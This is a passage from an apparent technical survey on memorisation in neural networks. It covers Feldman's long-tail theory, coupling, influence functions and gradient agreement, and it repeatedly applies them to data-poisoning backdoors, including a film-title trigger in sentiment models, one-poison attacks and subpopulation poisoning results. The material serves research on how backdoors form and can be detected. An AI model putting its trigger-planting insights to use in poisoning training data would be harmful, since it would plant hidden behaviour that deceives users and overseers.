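| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of these test examples depended on a single training example, as one would expect if both came from a subpopulation that appeared only once in the training set. Handwritten digits vary little and MNIST has many examples of each digit, which would explain why the dataset yielded so few pairs.

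Feldman and Zhang then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training examples in the pairs, at most 1,015 images. Over 100 runs, average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test pictures in the pairs it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The memorised photographs therefore helped almost only with the few test pictures that resembled them. A memorised label did spread to new inputs, but usually to only one or two.

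Pairs with influence scores above 0.4 were almost always near duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100, or photographs taken in the same session. Recognising a second copy of a picture is weak evidence about subpopulations. However, more than 80% of the scores were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar subjects in unrelated photographs. Feldman and Zhang also counted only pairs with matching labels, which leaves out any harm that a memorised example does to pictures of other classes.

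The selection was fairly stable. Two separate rounds of 2,000 networks on CIFAR-100 produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, with about 82% in common. Other network designs of similar accuracy produced much the same examples.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster method, in which they trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and trained a new final layer on each subset. Only 38 examples then had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full training. The frozen layers had already trained on every example and had placed the memorised ones close to others of their class, so the final layer had almost nothing left to memorise. Most of the memorising evidently happens in the network's internal representation of the data.

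### Tests on text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal experiment on language tasks. They used the same SST-2 film reviews as Wang and colleagues, 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Yahoo! Answers sorted by topic, and 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

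They first checked whether the memorised sentences were atypical. SST-2 includes ratings for individual phrases, so they could measure the share of positive phrases in each review. In negative reviews, that share averaged 23.24%, but it was 35.80% in the most memorised tenth and 14.92% in the least memorised tenth. Positive reviews showed the reverse pattern, with an average of 86.39% and only 74.00% in the most memorised tenth. In SNLI, one of the most memorised examples required inferring that a man at a keyboard is playing the piano, and the words "keyboard" and "piano" occurred together only twice in the training data.

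Removing the most memorised 30% of SST-2 lowered test accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, against 0.70 for a random 30%. The other two datasets showed the same pattern. Zheng and Jiang conclude that the theory holds for text, but their results support only a weaker claim. A negative review with a lot of praise in it is harder to classify than most, but such reviews could be quite common rather than a rare subpopulation. Zheng and Jiang also didn't look for individual pairs of training and test examples, and such pairs were the best evidence for photographs.

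Zheng and Jiang's scores are also less reliable. They used influence functions instead of retraining models. These functions use the slope and curvature of the training error to estimate how a model would change if one example counted slightly less. Usynin and colleagues report that such estimates correlate poorly with true leave-one-out values in deep networks, and they prefer methods based on retraining. To save computing time, Zheng and Jiang also kept four of DistilBERT's six layers fixed, along with its word representations. As a check, they applied their method to CIFAR-10 photographs, and removing the top-scoring examples again did more damage than removing random ones. This supports the broad ranking but doesn't show that the individual scores are right.

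When they broke each memorisation score down by word, the parts that needed the most memorising usually pointed to the wrong label, such as "tremendous promise" in a negative review. In a backdoor attack with a single poisoned review, those parts would be the insults in the carrier text, not the trigger. A high memorisation score for that review would therefore be poor evidence that the model had learned anything about the trigger.

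### Recent challenges

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether suppressing memorisation hurts performance. They gave every training image a second, random label and added an output layer to predict that label from the network's internal representation. At first the random labels trained only this extra layer, so the main task was unaffected. By the end of training on ImageNet, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, so the representation held enough detail to tell most training images apart.

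They then penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded, which could reduce the layer's success rate to chance. On ImageNet, the best setting raised test accuracy by 1.5%, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy.

The ImageNet result is evidence against the view that more memorisation is always better, but it doesn't refute Feldman. The extra layer measures whether a representation identifies individual images, whereas Feldman's score measures whether the network had to be trained on an image to learn its true label. A representation can identify a particular photograph of a typical cat even if that photograph's memorisation score is near zero. The two experiments also used different types of network, so the dataset may not explain the difference in their results. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when the training set undersamples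 the population, which is close to the condition in Feldman's theory.

Li and colleagues object instead to the theory's assumptions. In their summary, it requires rare subpopulations to make up a sizeable share of the data, perhaps 5–10%, and wrong labels to be few. Their complaint about confusing noise with unusual examples extends to this theory, but seems only partly fair here. Feldman's argument is that an algorithm can't tell a wrong label from a rare example after seeing it only once, not that the two are alike. If someone checks the labels by hand, the algorithm has more information and the conclusion changes.

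Brown and colleagues proved a stronger theorem, that near-optimal models for certain tasks must retain almost all the information in their singletons, not just the labels. Li and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes extreme data, and that it is unclear what happens when a subpopulation has more than one example. Poisoned examples that share a trigger form a subpopulation of this kind.

### What carries over to planted data

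The theorem describes the lowest error that any algorithm could reach. It doesn't predict what gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains networks, will do with a given example. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, partly answered that question for a linear model. Such a model adds up a weight for each feature in an input, much like the toy phrase classifier for the James Bond attack. In their setup, the features have long-tailed frequencies, each example contains only a few of them, and there are far more features than examples.

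Under these conditions, gradient descent recovers the weights of the common features and of many features that occur only once. Most examples contain at most one rare feature, so whatever part of the label the common features don't explain is attributed to the rare one. The model can then handle inputs that combine rare features it never saw together. In the version with noisy labels, the expected squared error on an input with t such features is at most about σ²t, where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is because the weight of a feature seen once absorbs roughly all the noise in the label of that one example.

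Zhou and colleagues found something similar in neural networks that had to add the values of three pictures. Some pictures came from classes that occurred only once in training. Networks that had memorised the training data could use these classes in new sums. Networks did much worse if strong regularisation prevented memorisation or if they processed the three pictures as a single image.

If the rare feature is a trigger added to an ordinary bad review, the trigger's weight in the linear model takes on the whole difference between the review's true score and the planted label. A single poisoned example could then be enough to create a working backdoor. Wang and colleagues needed far more than one poisoned example with BERT, so real language models don't seem to isolate the trigger as cleanly.

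The argument from repetition also assumes that the training examples come from the same source as the inputs the network will face later. An attacker can break this assumption by planting a few examples. In the example with 1,000 draws, two planted examples from an invented subpopulation look just like the points in the last row of the table, so correct reasoning from the prior gives a 99.7% probability that the subpopulation is one of the more common ones. Among 50,000 Zipf-distributed examples, 50 planted ones would suggest a frequency of about 0.1%, although the true frequency in ordinary use is practically zero. Fitting the poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a good algorithm has reason to fit them only because they look like genuine repetitions.

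It is also unclear whether poisoned examples form a subpopulation at all. In Feldman's model, every input belongs to exactly one subpopulation, and all its members have the same true label. A scathing sentence about James Bond could belong with other scathing sentences or with other sentences that contain the title. If it belongs with the scathing sentences, it is a mislabelled example from a well-covered subpopulation, and the theory gives no reason to memorise it. If the title sets it apart, the 50 poisoned sentences form a small subpopulation with a consistent label, and a good algorithm will fit them.

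The theory doesn't determine which description is right. Feldman notes that subpopulations need not match human categories and that they depend on how the algorithm represents the data, which often involves fairly low-level features. A fixed phrase or a coloured patch is a low-level feature, so it could well define a subpopulation for a network even if no person would group the data that way. Attackers can also improve their chances by choosing which examples carry the trigger. Li and colleagues describe work that plants triggers on examples that are hard for networks to learn, such as those with a high training error or those the network repeatedly learns and forgets. Such examples probably have fewer close neighbours whose labels contradict the planted one.

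Even then, Feldman's argument that memorising is necessary applies only to singletons, and a poisoned example with 49 companions is not one. The argument still implies that getting a repeated point wrong raises the expected error, and does so more the more often the point appears. Because the model treats each subpopulation as a single point, fitting one member also labels all the others correctly. Members of real subpopulations differ, so Feldman has to add coupling as a separate assumption for them.

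## How fitting one example changes predictions on others

The exact photographs or sentences in a training set almost never appear again, so fitting them is of almost no use in itself. Feldman points out that changing a trained model's answers on the training inputs alone could reduce its training accuracy to zero while leaving its accuracy on new inputs practically the same. Fitting a rare example is useful only if it also changes the predictions on similar inputs.

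### Coupling

Feldman's Definition 3.1 makes the coupling assumption exact. Take a training input x from a subpopulation with exactly l examples in the training set. Train many models on that set and record how often they give x each possible label. Then do the same for inputs x′ drawn at random from the same subpopulation. The algorithm has coupling strength λ_l if, for every such training set and every such x,

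TV(labels for x, labels for x′) ≤ 1 − λ_l

TV stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. The two distributions must be identical if λ_l = 1 and can differ by any amount if λ_l = 0.

Theorem 3.2 carries the earlier lower bound on error over to subpopulations whose members differ:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + E[Σ λ_l τ_l × (number of subpopulations seen l times that the algorithm mislabels)]

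τ_l is again the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen l times. If the algorithm mislabels only a fraction of the l examples, the subpopulation counts as that fraction of a mistake.

For an algorithm that always produces the same model from the same data, the bound follows easily. If the model mislabels x, coupling means that at least a share λ_l of the subpopulation gets the same wrong label. For random training, though, the theorem as printed is too strong. Imagine an algorithm that labels all new members of a subpopulation correctly but mislabels the training example in 10% of runs. The two distributions differ by 0.1, so λ_l = 0.9 satisfies the definition, and the theorem then implies extra error that the algorithm doesn't have. What the definition does guarantee, for any label y, is

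Pr[model gives x′ the label y] ≥ Pr[model gives x the label y] − (1 − λ_l)

If a network gives a poisoned example its target label in 99% of runs and λ_l is 0.9, it must give that label to at least 89% of the example's subpopulation.

Explaining backdoors by coupling is nearly circular. If the poisoned examples form a subpopulation, its other members are new carriers with the trigger, so strong coupling is little more than another name for high seen-trigger success. The definition also places no restriction on subpopulations without training examples, because most algorithms' predictions vary a lot in regions with no data. If each trigger defines its own subpopulation, coupling therefore implies nothing about triggers the attacker never used.

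### Two cases where coupling follows from the data

Feldman explains why coupling occurs in two simple kinds of algorithm. For the easier one, the nearest-neighbour method, suppose that every input is closer to all members of its own subpopulation than to any outsider, and that the training examples within a subpopulation share a label. A single training example then determines the label predicted for its whole subpopulation, so every λ_l equals 1. If one example affects only part of its subpopulation, λ_1 is the fraction it affects.

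The second case is a linear classifier, where Theorem 3.5 requires conditions on both the data and the classifier. Cosine similarity measures how closely two inputs align in direction. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

- Two inputs from the same subpopulation must have a cosine similarity of at least c, where c is at most 1/2.
- An input's cosine similarity with any weighted combination of inputs from other subpopulations must lie within c²/(8√n) of zero, where n is the number of training examples.
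- The weights must themselves be a weighted sum of training inputs, and must separate the classes with at least half the widest possible margin, which is the gap between the training inputs and the decision boundary.

If the first two conditions hold with probability at least 1 − δ² for the training inputs together with one new input from each subpopulation seen once, then with probability 1 − δ the classifier has λ_1 ≥ 1 − δ. Intuitively, a new input is almost at right angles to everything in the training set except the one example from its own subpopulation, so that example determines the sign of the new input's score.

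These conditions are demanding. With 1,000 examples and c = 1/2, the similarity to other subpopulations must stay below about 0.001. Feldman shows that subpopulations with randomly placed centres satisfy the conditions in around n² dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For CIFAR10's 50,000 training photographs, that would be 2.5 billion dimensions, but each photograph consists of only 3,072 numbers. Fewer dimensions might be enough, but the conditions can't hold unless there are more dimensions than examples. A poisoned film review would also break the second condition, because its carrier shares most of its words with honest reviews. Moreover, the theorem bounds only λ_1, the coupling for singletons, whereas backdoors usually rely on many poisoned examples.

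Feldman thinks deep networks are likely to show coupling too, but he argues this only by analogy. In their last hidden layer, trained networks behave in some ways like nearest-neighbour methods and in others like linear classifiers. He and Chiyuan Zhang later found pairs of related training and test photographs that support his view, but nobody has derived coupling from how deep networks train.

### Gradients that point the same way

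A more general mechanism requires no subpopulations. The gradient g(x) of the loss, or training error, on example x lists its slope with respect to every parameter. A training step on x moves the parameters θ a small distance η against that gradient. For another example x′, the loss after the step is approximately

L(x′; θ − η g(x)) ≈ L(x′; θ) − η g(x) · g(x′)

The inner product g(x) · g(x′) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training on x also reduces the loss on x′ if the inner product is positive, and increases it if the inner product is negative. If the inner product is zero, the loss on x′ does not change, to a first approximation.

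In a linear model, this inner product is the overlap between the two inputs, times a factor that depends on their labels and current scores. For the phrase classifier used earlier to explain the James Bond attack, the overlap is the number of shared phrases, provided that none occurs twice. Sentences with no phrase in common can't affect each other in that classifier, but they can in a deep network, because different words may activate the same internal features, so training on either sentence adjusts some of the same parameters. This is probably how poisoned sentences without any part of the film's title could still affect reviews that contained it. The overlap also changes during training, so two inputs that are unrelated at the start may be closely related by the end.

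Influence functions extend this from one step to the end of training. Adding one example x to a training set of n examples changes the final loss on x′ by approximately

−(1/n) g(x′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. Its inverse gives more weight to directions where the loss curves gently, since the parameters can move farther there. If H is the identity matrix, only the gradient product remains.

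The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that H has an inverse. It also assumes that the new example moves the parameters only a little, so that a quadratic approximates the loss well. But in deep networks, training often stops short of a minimum, the loss is almost flat in many directions, and a few dozen poisoned examples can move the parameters a long way.

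Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, used both approximations to design poisoned photographs that would make a gender classifier err on ten chosen groups of faces. For each group, they began with as many wrongly labelled images as the group had members, then adjusted the pixels. In one version they trained only the last layer of a network, about 8,000 parameters, with a penalty that gives the loss a single minimum. Unadjusted images raised the error on the groups by an average of 8.4 percentage points, images adjusted using gradient products by 15.5, and images adjusted using influence functions by 38.6.

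When they trained all 134 million parameters, the gradient method did worse than no adjustment, at 18.2 points against 23.5, and the influence calculation was too slow to finish. So the approximations worked where their assumptions held and failed in the full network. Gradients measured at one moment are therefore a poor guide to what a deep network will predict after thousands of steps, though this doesn't refute the account of a single training step.

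A single training example can change many predictions at once if someone designs it to. In an earlier attack by Koh and Liang, one altered training image made a model misclassify 53% of 30 photographs of one author's dog. Jagielski and colleagues repeated the attack on ten random sets of 30 dog photographs and on ten sets of photographs that the network represented similarly. In the five most successful attempts of each kind, one training image flipped an average of 24% of the predictions in the random sets and 60% in the similar sets. The attack failed completely on several sets of both kinds. A different attack, which planted 500 altered images, had success rates over all attempts of 7.2% on random sets and 13.4% on similar ones. Predictions on related inputs change together more easily, but an optimised image shows the most that one example can do, and ordinary examples surely do less.

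### A toy model with one trigger

A small linear model illustrates why 50 different carriers affect new inputs so differently from 50 copies of one carrier, but its numbers don't describe any real network.

Let each poisoned input be xᵢ = cᵢ + t, where cᵢ is the carrier and t the trigger. The k carriers have length 1 and are at right angles to each other and to the trigger, whose squared length is 0.25. The classifier scores an input as w · x and must give every poisoned input a score of 1. Many weight vectors w do this, and the model uses the shortest, which is where gradient descent on a linear model's squared error ends if it starts from zero, as Zhou and colleagues note.

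The shortest w must be a weighted sum of the training inputs, because any part of it at right angles to all of them would add length without changing their scores. The inputs all play the same role, so they get the same weight a:

w = a(x₁ + … + x_k)

The inner product of a poisoned input with itself is 1.25, and with any other poisoned input it is 0.25. Its score is therefore a(1 + 0.25k), which must equal 1, so a = 1/(1 + 0.25k). Now put the trigger on a new carrier c at right angles to everything so far. It overlaps with each training input only in the trigger, and its score is

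w · (c + t) = 0.25k / (1 + 0.25k)

With k exact duplicates, training imposes the same condition k times, so the solution is the one for k = 1.

| Number of poisoned examples | Score from the trigger, all carriers different | Score from each training carrier, all carriers different | Score from the trigger, exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
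| 100 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A weight on the trigger helps fit every example, while a weight on one carrier helps fit only one, so the trigger becomes more useful as the number of carriers grows. Exact duplicates always pair the trigger with the same carrier, so the carrier keeps most of the credit however many copies there are. A hundred examples made from four carriers, each copied 25 times, would give 0.50.

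The model also reproduces the fall in memorisation scores described earlier. If we remove one of k poisoned examples and retrain, the score on the removed example drops by 1 when k = 1, by 0.57 when k = 4, and by 0.04 when k = 100.

Unlike this model, real training stops after a finite time. Under gradient descent with the same small steps, 100 duplicates would reach their required score almost five times as fast as 100 different carriers (the rates are in the ratio 125 to 26). Copies speed up fitting without making the result more general. The model's features are also fixed, whereas a network can learn to represent a trigger more strongly, which would raise the 0.25, or to represent different carriers in the same way.

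The largest omission is clean data that push the score the other way. Suppose that training on ordinary negative reviews has already fixed the score for their shared features at −1. The trigger and the rest of the carrier must then supply 2 instead of 1. One poisoned example would raise the score of a new negative review with the trigger to −0.60, which is still negative. The score would reach exactly 0 after four poisoned examples and 0.92 after 100.

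Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analyse honest and poisoned data together. They study linear models with two classes that form overlapping clouds of points, and an attacker who adds a trigger of strength α to some members of one class and relabels them. For squared error, the weight that the model learns in the trigger's direction has the form

Aα / (B + Cα²)

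where A, B and C depend on the data and the share of poisoned examples. The weight rises with α, peaks and then falls. A very strong trigger lets the model reach the planted label with a small weight, and a small weight does little when the trigger at test time is fainter. The toy model has the same shape, because a trigger of length α gets a weight of kα/(1 + kα²) in its direction.

Flynn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, when they poisoned 5% of a two-class dataset with a small corner patch. Their triggers also worked best in directions where the clean data varied least. This matches the result from the phrase classifier, where rare phrases were the easiest to plant.

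The low score of 0.20 for a single poisoned example depends on the trigger being short. With a squared length of 25, the same formula gives 0.96 for k = 1. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned example can be enough in linear models and a common type of neural network, if its trigger is strong enough. Their poisoned example consists only of the trigger, so training can't assign part of the association to an ordinary carrier. So there can't be a universal minimum number of repetitions.

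### Rare features in new combinations

A single example can also be enough with a weak trigger, if the honest data keep the model from fitting the planted label through the carrier. In the toy model, each carrier has a component in a direction that no other example uses. If q is the squared length of that component and k is the number of planted examples, the trigger's share of the credit is 0.25k/(q + 0.25k). With one planted example, this share is 0.20 when q = 1, 0.83 when q = 0.05, and 1 when q = 0.

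The linear theory of Zhou and colleagues is close to this last case, because the other examples fix the weights of the common features, so only the rare feature can account for the rest of the label. The argument requires that rare features seldom occur together. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, errors grew when the feature frequencies fell off slowly and more examples contained several rare features. With noisy labels, the theory requires frequencies to fall off even faster. The squared error from a rare feature is then at most around σ² ln d / m, where σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of features and m the number of training examples that contain the rare feature. Repetition lowers this bound by averaging out the noise.

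In the picture-adding experiment, most pictures were handwritten digits, and the rare ones were ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of alphabets. Each character appeared once in training, and every test example combined two of them. The table shows the results for four network designs, with and without the strong penalty on large weights that prevented memorisation.

| Network | Test loss without penalty | Test loss with penalty |
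|---|---|---|
| Separate pictures, values added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate pictures, linear final layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate pictures, two final layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All pictures as a single image | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without the penalty, the last network had a training loss of only 0.002, so it had fitted the rare characters too, but it couldn't use them in a new combination. The effect of memorising a rare feature therefore spreads to new inputs only if the network represents that feature separately from its surroundings. Three of these networks had this separation built in, whereas a network that takes a whole review as input has to learn to separate the trigger from the carrier.

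The test used the same ten character drawings as training, so it doesn't show that the networks would recognise a fresh drawing of the same character. The experiment is closer to a fixed trigger on new carriers than to a new trigger. Zhou and colleagues also warn that memorising can do harm in new combinations if a rare feature has a wrong label or goes with a label only by accident, and both are true of a trigger.

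### Wrong labels for a whole group

Subpopulation poisoning tests for coupling without using a trigger. The attacker adds mislabelled but otherwise ordinary members of a group to the training set and checks whether the network then mislabels other members. In the main experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker could not see the real training set but had a separate sample from the same source. For a group with m training examples, the attacker added αm new members, all with the same wrong label. Target damage is the resulting rise in error on group members in the test set.

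Jagielski and colleagues usually defined the groups by sorting the data into 100 clusters according to a network's internal representation. The table gives the average damage over the five worst-hit groups, in percentage points. Its datasets include IMDB film reviews and UCI Adult, census records used to predict income.

| Data and training | Average group size | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
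| CIFAR-10, small network | 121 | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 181 | 29 | 62 | 63 |
| Faces, last layer only | 48 | 9 | 13 | 34 |
| Faces, all layers | 38 | 24 | 39 | 43 |
| IMDB, last layers of BERT | 171 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| IMDB, all of BERT | 136 | 4 | 13 | 30 |
| UCI Adult, small network | 45 | 19 | 34 | 37 |

These figures are for the groups where the attack worked best. The face data had only about 60 test photographs per cluster on average, so selecting these groups probably exaggerates the typical damage. The effect was still local, since at α = 1 average accuracy outside the targeted groups fell by no more than 2.9 points in any of these settings.

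With complete coupling, a learner that minimises its training mistakes would give each group the label that most of its examples have. Jagielski and colleagues prove that an attacker can defeat such a learner by planting fewer than twice as many examples as the smallest group is expected to have. Complete coupling would also make the change abrupt. At α = 0.5, when a third of the group's examples have the wrong label, the group's predictions should stay the same, and at α = 2 they should all flip. The networks in the study showed only partial coupling. The large CIFAR-10 network was already 29 points worse at α = 0.5 and only 63 points worse at α = 2. No group fell to zero accuracy, and the attack hardly affected review classification when only the last layers of BERT were trainable.

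The damage also depended on how the network represented the data. In the small CIFAR-10 network, it was 19 points for clusters based on raw pixels and 33 for clusters based on the network's last layer. In the large network, damage fell from 62 points to 16 when the clusters came from a different network's representation. On the census data, damage to groups that people would recognise, defined by education, race and gender, was about half that to clusters at α = 2. Training examples therefore mainly affect predictions on examples that the network itself represents as similar.

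In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) later ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on groups defined by human annotations. They changed the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones, so α = 2 means that two thirds of a group had the wrong label. They proved a result like Jagielski and colleagues', again only for complete coupling. Their attack needs to relabel twice as many examples as the group is expected to have, so the theorem shows little more than that relabelling a whole group works.

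In experiments on CivilComments, a set of 269,037 training comments labelled as toxic or not, the damage at α = 2 averaged 79 points for a group of 5,541 comments. For 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists, it averaged 48 points but depended on model size, ranging from 2 points for the smallest version of BERT to 82 for a medium one. Damage to the smallest groups was low for every model, averaging 4 points in CivilComments and 9 in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, even at high poisoning rates.

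Small groups resisted the attacks, which is hard to reconcile with any simple claim that networks pick up rare associations easily. CelebA's smallest groups had a few hundred members, so the strongest attacks relabelled at least 150 photographs, yet they barely affected predictions on the rest of the group. The networks may have memorised the wrong labels one by one without changing their other predictions, which would be a failure of coupling, or they may not have fitted the wrong labels at all. Target damage is measured only on new inputs, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

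Group size may not be the cause either, since at a fixed α a larger group also contains more poisoned examples. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) tested linear classifiers on the census data and, according to Gupta and colleagues, found no correlation between a group's size and its vulnerability. Vulnerability varied widely between groups even under stronger attacks. The networks in the 2020 and 2024 studies were also small by current standards. *(A)iSpy* (2026) described successful attacks on chosen clusters in image models up to ViT-Base, but these attacks changed labels during training instead of in the dataset.

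Gupta and colleagues suspect that damage is greater when a group is easier to identify from the data. For groups that made up 3% of the training set, damage reached about 80 points in the census data, where the defining features are columns in the table. It reached about 35 points in CivilComments, where a few specific words mark most groups, and 25 in CelebA, where the network has to infer age or hair colour from pixels. The three datasets differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a conjecture. But it agrees with the toy model, in which training assigns more of the credit to a longer trigger, and it would help explain why 50 sentences with the same film title had an effect that 150 relabelled faces did not.

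## Which patterns networks learn first

The toy model with one trigger describes where training ends, but not the order in which a network learns patterns. That order matters for backdoors. People often stop training before a network has fitted every example, so a rule that would form late may never form. A defender may also be able to spot poisoned examples if the network learns them unusually fast.

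Much of the early evidence comes from Arpit and colleagues, who trained networks on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, and versions of both with random labels or random pixels.

### Real data compared with noise

In one experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained a network for a single pass through the data 100 times, each time with different starting parameters and a different order of examples. They then counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If all examples were equally hard, the counts would differ only by chance. For instance, if the network had a 50% chance of getting each example right, it would classify about 95% of the examples correctly in 40 to 60 of the runs. The counts for random pixels varied about as much as expected by chance. The counts for real data varied much more, because the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong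 almost every time. Arpit and colleagues conjecture that the easy examples follow simple patterns, which a network reliably learns in its first pass.

They also tracked their proxy for memorisation, called loss-sensitivity, through training. For a training example x, it is the average over training steps t of

‖∂L_t/∂x‖₁

where L_t is the loss after t steps and the bars stand for the sum of absolute values over the pixels of x. To measure how unevenly this sensitivity was spread, they used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all examples have the same value and close to 1 if a few examples have nearly all of it. If 100 out of 1,000 examples shared all the sensitivity equally, the coefficient would be 0.9. It was higher for real digits than for random data. The difference remained when every example had a class of its own, so that the network had to identify each one separately.

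Arpit and colleagues take this as a sign that networks probably don't memorise real data, or at least not the way they memorise noise. The experiment used only 1,000 shrunken images of digits and a network with two layers of 16 units. The result also fits Feldman's theory quite well, since he expects a minority of rare examples to matter much more than the rest.

Arpit and colleagues also compared how many passes a network needs to reach 100% training accuracy. Adding examples or removing hidden units lengthened training, and did so much more when random pixels replaced some of the pictures. A new photograph of a cat often follows patterns the network has already learned, but the network has to store each new noise picture separately. On MNIST, the best accuracy on held-back pictures also required a larger network when the training data contained noise. They suggest that the extra units let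 the network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from real examples. On CIFAR-10, noise again called for a larger network when it took the form of random pixels, but not when it took the form of random labels.

To measure the complexity of what a network had learned, they introduced the critical sample ratio. An input x is critical if there is another input x̂ such that

‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ r and the network gives x and x̂ different labels

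The first condition means that no pixel differs by more than r. They set r to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, far too little for a person to notice. The ratio is the share of held-back inputs that are critical. A high ratio means that boundaries between predicted classes run close to many inputs, as they must if the network has formed small regions for individual exceptions. The search for x̂ can miss, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one.

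The critical sample ratio rose gradually during training and then levelled off, and it was higher for networks trained on noise. When 20% to 80% of the labels in a dataset were random, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the ratio rose sharply. The network had evidently learned the general patterns first, then partly lost them as it fitted the wrong labels.

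These experiments are good evidence about wrong labels scattered at random. But none of the datasets contained a small group of wrong labels that shared a cue, so the experiments don't settle how early a network learns a trigger.

### Why agreement speeds up learning

In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) proposed a reason why networks learn shared patterns first. Each training step moves the parameters against the sum of the examples' gradients. When the gradients of many examples point the same way, they add up to a large change. Gradients that point in unrelated directions each make only a small change, and conflicting gradients cancel.

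For a small step of size η, the total loss changes by approximately

−η ‖g‖² = −η (Σ ‖g_e‖² + Σ g_e · g_e′)

where g is the sum of the gradients g_e of the individual examples and the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different examples. Suppose that there are m examples with gradients of length 1. If the gradients are all at right angles, ‖g‖² equals m, and if they are identical, it equals m². In the second case the loss on each example falls m times as fast.

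Real examples lie in between. Suppose each example's gradient has a component of length 0.6 in a direction shared by all the examples and a component of length 0.8 in a direction of its own. The loss on one example then falls by η times the dot product of its gradient and the sum of all the examples' gradients.

| Examples | Sum of the shared parts | Fall in loss on each example, divided by η |
|---|---|---|
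| One example alone | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 50 examples whose labels agree | 30 | 18.64 |
| 50 examples, with 25 pushing each way | 0 | 0.64 |

In the middle row, the shared direction contributes 0.6 × 30 = 18 and the example's own direction contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In the last row, the conflicting labels cancel the shared contribution, leaving only the example's own direction. A random split is rarely exactly even, so a little of the shared contribution usually remains, which helps the examples on the larger side and hurts the rest.

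Removing one of the 50 agreeing examples would lower the shared sum only from 30 to 29.4, so examples of the patterns that a network learns early should also have low memorisation scores.

Chatterjee tested the idea on MNIST by shuffling the labels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training digits. A network with one hidden layer eventually fitted all five versions perfectly, but it took longer as the noise increased, and it learned the intact examples faster than the corrupted ones. He then estimated how much each group contributed to the fall in the loss. With 25% or 50% noise, the intact examples contributed more at first, and the corrupted ones contributed more later, once the network had fitted the intact ones. With 75% noise this crossover didn't appear. After adjusting for the size of the two groups, the difference between them was in the expected direction in the first ten steps,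 though Chatterjee describes the evidence as not overwhelming.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, later introduced a single measure of agreement between gradients. Its values for several common image networks were very different on real and random data.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, compared training on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels. Their network began to fit the true labels at once, but with random labels it first went through what they call a hunting stage, in which gradients were small and accuracy hardly moved, before fitting the data quickly. In their explanation, conflicting gradients partly cancel until the network has found internal features that place pictures with the same random label close together, after which the gradients agree again. They measured the size of the gradients but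 not their agreement, so the cancelling is an inference.

They also found that networks trained on true labels ended up very similar to one another, even with different designs, while those trained on random labels differed from run to run. One would expect this if shared patterns constrain what a network learns much more than noise does.

Gradient agreement cannot fully explain the course of training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that the intuition holds only at the very beginning, when the network still misclassifies most examples. Once the network classifies the ordinary examples correctly, their gradients shrink, and a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the total gradient. Chatterjee's crossover is consistent with this.

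The objection suggests that a network could also learn a trigger later in training. In the phrase classifier used earlier for the James Bond attack, a badly fitted example produced a gradient about fifty times as large as a well-fitted one. So 50 poisoned sentences could have little effect while thousands of ordinary reviews dominate the gradient, but a considerable effect once the network has learned those reviews.

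### The dispute over regularisation

If networks memorise noise late, it may be possible to prevent this without lowering their accuracy on real data. Arpit and colleagues tried several regularisers on a CIFAR-10 network, including weight decay (a penalty on large weights), random noise added to the pictures or the hidden layers, and dropout (switching off a random selection of units at each step). They varied the strength of each one and measured how well the network fitted random labels, as well as its best accuracy on held-back pictures with true labels. Strengthening several of the regularisers made random labels harder to fit, with little or no loss of accuracy on real data. Dropout worked best, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered pictures designed to fool the network.

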